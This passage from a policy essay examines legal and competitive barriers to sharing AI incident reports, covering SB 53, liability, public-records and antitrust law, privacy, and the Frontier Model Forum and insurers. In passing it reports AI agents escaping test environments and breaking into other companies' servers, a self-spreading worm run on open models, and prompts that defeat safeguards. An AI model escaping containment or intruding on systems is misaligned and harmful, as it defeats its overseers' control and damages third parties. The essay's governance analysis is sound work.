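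A more serious problem is that these duties depend on the developer noticing the event. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a company that does not look for escapes has nothing to report. Compulsory near-miss reports would further disadvantage companies that search their logs, much as California's disengagement reports made cautious test drivers look bad. LawAI therefore wants developers to have a legal duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures. That duty seems at least as important as the reporting duty, because without it a law on near misses might mainly discourage companies from looking for them.

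### Open models and small developers

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. The legislature wrote in the law that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that models less advanced than frontier models can already pose serious risks. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and that the worm could change its strategy as it moved between devices. Training methods are also becoming more efficient, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. The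 paper proposes judging risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

When others download and run an open model, its developer does not see the logs. The business running the model may see a failure, but SB 53 does not require it to report one. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to extend to everyone in the supply chain. LawAI's narrower proposal would require a frontier developer to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, whatever their size. This would remove the doubt about OpenAI's internal model, but it would not cover a small company that had never trained a large model.

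One argument for the thresholds is that the most serious escapes companies have disclosed so far involved models from a few large developers, so a state office with limited staff could reasonably start with them. But those developers also have extensive logs and the staff to search them, which makes escapes easier to find. If an agent built on an open model broke into a small company's server, the intrusion might never be connected with the model.

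Some failures have no single developer to report them. Fernández Ashman and colleagues point to Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. The draft EU guidelines on Article 73 are written as if one system causes one incident, so each seller could truthfully say its software had worked as intended. The draft also gives users, researchers and civil society groups no structured way to report such a pattern.

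California also accepts reports from the public, through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. A researcher who caught an open model's agents breaking into servers could file a report, but the break-in would count as a critical safety incident only if the model was above the size threshold and the break-in fell into one of the four categories.

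## Legal and competitive barriers to sharing

Most legally required incident reports go to government offices, and California's office must keep the reports it receives confidential. Other developers will usually learn of a failure only if someone shares it voluntarily, and a company's lawyers can give several reasons against doing so.

### Liability

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant, unprivileged documents from the other. This process, called discovery, covers emails, bug reports and internal analyses of what went wrong. In a product liability case, where someone seeks damages for harm from a defective product, a memo showing that engineers knew of a fault before release can help the plaintiff win.

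McGregor thinks fear of liability is why companies have not built the incident collections he hoped for. Plaintiffs must show a harm to win damages, and an incident record lists harms. He cites a March 2026 trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable and ordered them to pay damages, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. He also points to Character.AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide and a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. Lawyers could still advise engineers to write less down because of the social media verdict, even though it does not bind other courts and did not concern language models.

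McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have in-house lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a drug. The lawyers would study the case with the engineers, and the product team would receive an instruction to check doses against a reference table. The team might never see a memo about who was hurt or how long the company had known.

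One objection to keeping the company's analysis under attorney-client privilege is that it hides evidence from the person who took the dose. Privilege protects communications made to get legal advice but not the underlying facts, so the victim's lawyers could still obtain the chat log and any earlier complaints. They would then have to reconstruct the company's analysis from raw records, which is expensive and may fail. The objection has some precedent, since *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that insurers have sometimes helped their customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

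McGregor's arrangement may also fail to protect an analysis from disclosure in a lawsuit. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons. A court could apply the same reasoning to an analysis written to improve a product. A company that shares a privileged analysis with a competitor or a public database also normally gives up the privilege. The arrangement could therefore help a company learn from its own failures, but it does little to help others learn from them.

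A fairer compromise would protect the analysis while keeping the facts available to victims. US evidence rules already go a small way towards this. A plaintiff cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, but this rule generally does not cover the memo explaining why the repair was needed.

### Public-records law

Anyone may request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can withhold confidential business information. The Supreme Court set the current test for confidentiality in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. The court dropped lower courts' requirement for proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Commercial information now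 counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The court did not decide whether that promise is necessary.

An AI developer would therefore have to show that it normally keeps near-miss reports private, but not that competitors could profit from them. As a result, a company that publishes most of its incidents has a weaker claim to confidentiality for the next one than a company that publishes none.

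An older case more closely resembles AI incident reporting. The nuclear operators' institute wrote reports on safety events at power plants and gave them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that it not release them. A campaign group requested the reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold them. The ruling removed a reason for the industry to stop sharing with its regulator, but it also kept the reports from people who lived near the plants.

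In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked for clearer guidance on when the public can obtain sensitive information that companies volunteer to agencies. A written promise of confidentiality would settle much of this uncertainty under the Argus Leader test. California's blanket exemption gives companies more certainty but leaves outsiders dependent on an annual summary. A two-part form would be better, with a public account of what the system did and how much harm followed, and a confidential part for logs and unfixed weaknesses. The agency would have to decide what belongs in each part, because if companies decided, the public part might come to look like Tesla's redacted crash narratives.

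### Antitrust

The Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information can break this law if it helps competitors raise prices or cut output. Agri Stats, which ran an information exchange for the meat industry, allegedly did this by distributing competitively sensitive data among producers. It recently settled with the Justice Department, according to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*.

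US companies once had written guidance on which information exchanges were safe under antitrust law. The best-known rules, issued in 1993 for health care, were also used by other industries. A survey of prices or costs was normally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five companies, none contributing more than 25%. The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have withdrawn those rules. In 2024 they also withdrew general guidelines from 2000, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. Frontier AI would have fitted the old rules badly because the market is so concentrated. By Trout and colleagues' figures, three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so at least one of them must have more than 25%.

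An incident report can leave out prices and costs. A description of how an agent escaped from a test environment does not help companies raise prices. The risk comes from details such as release dates, customers' names or the news that a competitor has stopped a training run. A third party could remove these before passing the report on.

In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. This is the prominent antitrust dispute in AI, and it does not concern incident sharing. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not intend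 to wait for one. The plaintiffs present these statements as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky.

The case could make companies more cautious about sharing incidents, even though it isn't about that, because a complaint now cites asking whether a conversation is lawful as evidence of guilt. The companies have few allies in their request for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

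A narrower exemption would be easier to defend. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reproduces a draft that would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or mitigate a frontier model risk. "Assistance" is vague enough to raise the same suspicion as the broader request. An exemption limited to descriptions of past events and known weaknesses would cover nearly everything that belongs in an incident record.

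Congress may not have to act. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have asked for comments on new guidance, including on data sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, wants that guidance to contain safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. His argument seems right for incident reports that contain no commercial details.

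### Users' privacy

The log is often the most useful record of an AI failure, but it can contain someone's medical history or a client's accounts. European data protection law requires a legal ground for sharing such data and limits its use for purposes other than the original one.

Removing names does not always keep users anonymous. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, replacing their names with numbers. Reporters soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Chatbot logs may be easier to trace to a person, because people tell chatbots much more than they typed into search engines.

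Logs can nevertheless leave a company under strict conditions. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI, despite its privacy objections, to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The recipients were a limited group under court supervision, whereas a public database would open the conversations to anyone.

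Trout and colleagues call anonymising and aggregating incident data an "eminently solvable engineering problem". This is true of counts, types of failure and losses, but less true of full transcripts, because the details that identify a person may also be what caused the model to fail. Engineers can sometimes rewrite the case with an invented patient or company, and share that version if the model still makes the same mistake. Privacy is a smaller obstacle for failures in a company's own tests, which involve no users, though the logs may still contain data that an agent took from somebody else's server.

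### Contracts

Developers usually promise in their contracts to keep business customers' data confidential, and testing firms usually make the same promise to developers. If an AI agent deletes a bank's files, the developer may need the bank's permission before telling anyone.

Contracts can also silence staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after the news site Vox reported them. California's SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to use contracts to stop staff who work on safety risks from telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger. The law does not cover most near misses, and it does not let employees tell engineers at another company about the dangers they find.

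The simplest remedy for future contracts would be a standard clause that lets either side share an account of an incident, without naming the other, with a recipient both agreed on in advance. Existing contracts are harder to fix. Even the US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks, discussed below, leaves their contracts in force.

### Details that help attackers

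A report that explains how a model got past a safeguard can also show an attacker how to do it. Software companies deal with this by telling the maker first and publishing later, often after 90 days, so that the maker has time to fix the flaw. This practice suits AI models less well, because developers can rarely remove a weakness as cleanly as they patch code, and a trick that works on one model often works on others. In 2023 researchers found strings of text that defeated the safeguards of small open models, and many of them also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots.

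More than one company is therefore affected, and those companies need the details before the public does. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged this on a small scale. Before its members had a general agreement, it helped notify researchers at other companies about several methods Anthropic was publishing for defeating safeguards, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Export control law may restrict some such exchanges, and Meserole asked for guidance on that too.

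Secrecy on these grounds should have an end date. Withholding the exact prompt is reasonable while it still works, but it is much harder to justify withholding the fact that an incident happened or how many people it affected.

### Why a company may keep quiet anyway

The experience of US insurers suggests that many companies would not share data even if the law removed all of these obstacles. The McCarran-Ferguson Act's antitrust exemption allows insurers to pool claims data, but Trout and colleagues report that insurers have historically kept data to themselves in new lines of business when they thought doing so helped them set better prices.

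A simple model with invented figures explains why. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to share their incident reports. Reading the other's reports is worth $5 million to each company. Sharing its own costs a company $3 million in bad publicity, staff time and technical details that the other can use.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 3, B gains 5 |
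| A withholds | A gains 5, B loses 3 | Neither gains anything |

Whatever B does, A is $3 million better off if it withholds. The same is true of B, so both withhold, although each would gain $2 million if both shared.

The next table gives A's result, in millions of dollars, under three ways of changing the rules.

| | Both share | Only B shares | Only A shares | Neither shares | A's best choice |
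|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 | Withhold |
| Withholding brings an expected penalty of 4 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −4 | Share |
| Anonymity cuts the cost of sharing to 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 | Withhold |
| A club lets only those who share read the reports | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | Share if B does |

Compulsory reporting works if the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) exceeds the cost of sharing. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low in this example even if the state caught every violation. But a confidential report to a state office probably costs a company much less than telling its competitors, so a smaller penalty may be enough.

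Anonymity reduces the drawbacks of sharing incident reports, but a company still does better by withholding them as long as any drawback remains. Aviation solves this by giving pilots limited immunity in return for reporting, and that immunity is worth more to them than the trouble of filling in a form. An AI scheme could lower a company's fine if the company reports a failure before anyone else finds it.

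In a club where companies must share incident reports to receive them, a company should share if it expects the others to, but if all expect silence, none will start. The club also needs some way to check for withheld incidents, such as an auditor with access to logs, because a company that reports ten trivial cases and conceals a serious one looks like a good member. Entry conditions could keep small developers, which may have few incidents to offer, from getting warnings they need.

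The model is too pessimistic in two respects. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so B can punish A for withholding reports by withholding its own. If they exchange reports monthly, A gains $5 million once by withholding but would have earned $6 million from three months of sharing. This threat works only if B can tell whether A is withholding reports or had no incidents. The model also leaves out A's interest in B's safety, which is partly why nuclear operators share. If preventing an accident at B were worth more than $3 million to A, A would share even with no reports in return. AI companies have some of this interest, since a disaster could bring harsh regulation for everyone, but a company may also gain customers from a competitor's smaller failures.

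### Whether legal protection increases sharing

The closest existing legal model for sharing AI incident data is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or one another, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes. Sharing with the government under the act does not waive legal privilege, and the shared material is exempt from public-records requests. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat.

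The U.S. cyber threat-sharing law is in force only until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Its original authority ran out in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods and let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035. A long-term renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it because he wants to add limits on government pressure on social media companies.

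The uncertainty over a long-term extension is a rough test of whether the protections affect sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing during this period. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were considering whether to start. This is one person's impression, and the protections applied for most of that time. Companies that already share also have contracts and habits that continue through a short lapse.

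Other evidence suggests that legal protection alone is not enough to sustain sharing. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the law's protections stayed the same. One large participant had stopped contributing.

Daniel thinks the act's definitions could already cover much of what AI companies need to share, although he would like Congress to update them. The definitions fit an agent that breaks into a server much better than a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or an agent that invents earnings figures. Extending the act to AI would therefore mainly help with security incidents.

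Patient-safety law covers more kinds of failure. Under a 2005 federal act, hospitals can send analyses of errors to approved patient safety organisations, and courts generally cannot obtain them. The patient's medical record stays available, so victims can still get the basic facts. A similar rule for AI, close to the compromise suggested above, would protect a developer's explanation of why the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose but still let the user obtain the conversation.

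The privilege has limits that would matter for AI. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that it did not cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep, even if a hospital had also placed them in its protected system. Similarly, courts might be able to obtain a report that an AI developer had to write for a regulator, but not a fuller voluntary one about the same event.

The evidence that the act increased reporting is only indirect. The survey of physicians mentioned earlier measured only intentions. The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation and that nearly all of those considered it valuable. This shows that many hospitals will use a protected channel, but not how many of the reports they would have shared without one. GovAI's recommendation to test safe harbours for AI before adopting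 them widely is therefore sensible. A trial could protect reports of one type of failure for two years and compare their number and detail with those of reports on other types.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI companies have already built one sharing club by contract. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement that covers three kinds of information:

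- weaknesses in models, such as ways to defeat their safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models
- dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons, hacking and autonomous action

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. Recipients may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, so the companies can share without an exemption from that law.

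The agreement covers only severe risks to public safety and national security, so it would normally exclude a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice. Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum, including SpaceXAI, the Chinese companies and nearly every small developer, do not receive the information, and neither do the hospitals and banks that use the models. The Forum also takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

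The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety protocols. The Forum has used this material to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It has not published the number of reports, what each company contributed, or an example of a failure that a warning prevented. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the exchange is working well or whether a few members are contributing nearly everything.

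Events in the summer of 2026 tested the private channel. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and hacks another company seems to fit the category of dangerous capabilities. Yet Anthropic announced its own intrusions only after OpenAI had publicly admitted the Hugging Face attack. This is weak evidence against the private channel, because OpenAI went public a day after finding out. The wiki incident is a better test, since OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew of it for weeks before outsiders revealed it. There is no public information on whether they warned the other members.

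The Forum does not want sharing by itself to trigger a duty to report to a regulator, because companies would then share less. That is reasonable as long as a company cannot avoid a legal duty to report an incident by telling competitors about it first.

The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring what it can share with governments. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The idea came from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who proposed a body like the one through which US brokers regulate themselves (AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Such a body could require its members to share incidents. But US brokers generally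 have to join theirs to do business with the public, and a federal regulator supervises it. An AI company could stay out of a voluntary body, or leave when it had something to hide.

### A wider sharing centre

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies warn one another about cyberattacks. In 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed one for AI to help protect critical infrastructure. The effort appears to have stalled, and Trout and colleagues blame the lapses of the 2015 act for uncertainty among ISACs generally.

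There is demand for information and incident sharing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked possible improvements to AI security with help from more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. Information and incident sharing came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the study's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though those companies would gain more directly from other items on the list, such as audits.

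Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than build new ones, because trust takes time to develop. He runs one of the existing channels, but he has a point that new ones would take longer to establish. However, the existing channels connect developers with one another and with the government, while the businesses that use the models are the first to see many failures. An ISAC limited to critical infrastructure would not help much either because, as Trout and colleagues point out, it would miss the vast majority of the market for AI agents.

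One proposal is a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST that would accept reports from developers, their employees, businesses that use AI and insurers. Letting employees report directly would avoid the weakness of the railroads' scheme. A bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define types of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting, beginning with voluntary steps. McGregor expects the bill's terms and thresholds to be politically difficult.

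### Insurers as collectors

Insurers have a practical advantage over voluntary schemes because a company that wants its losses paid has to explain what happened. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim, and pool the results in a shared database. Each entry could include the model and product version, the estimated loss, the root cause, and redacted transcripts or records of the tools an agent used. Databases built from news stories lack most of these facts. Insurers could also work with model providers to track how much their customers use AI, which would supply the missing exposure data.

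Pooling of this kind has worked before. Anaesthetists and insurers in the United States studied closed malpractice claims together, and the lessons contributed to a sharp fall in deaths under anaesthesia, according to Trout and colleagues. Better monitoring equipment also spread during the same period, so the claims data probably explain only part of the decline.

Many of the plan's authors work for insurers, brokers or a company that specialises in insuring AI, all of which would profit from a larger market for AI insurance. This doesn't make the plan wrong, but it gives them a reason to favour data that help set prices, and they say openly that insurers have no interest in harms nobody can sue over. They also argue that insurers will cooperate because AI changes too fast for old data to remain a competitive advantage. That may be too hopeful, since an insurer can profit this year from data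 that will be out of date next year.

Claims data also leave out most near misses. When a permission check stops an agent from deleting a customer's files, nobody loses money, so nobody files a claim. Trout and colleagues themselves doubt that insurers or voluntary schemes could persuade developers to share near misses that might hurt their reputations. They conclude that governments will have to make some disclosure compulsory.
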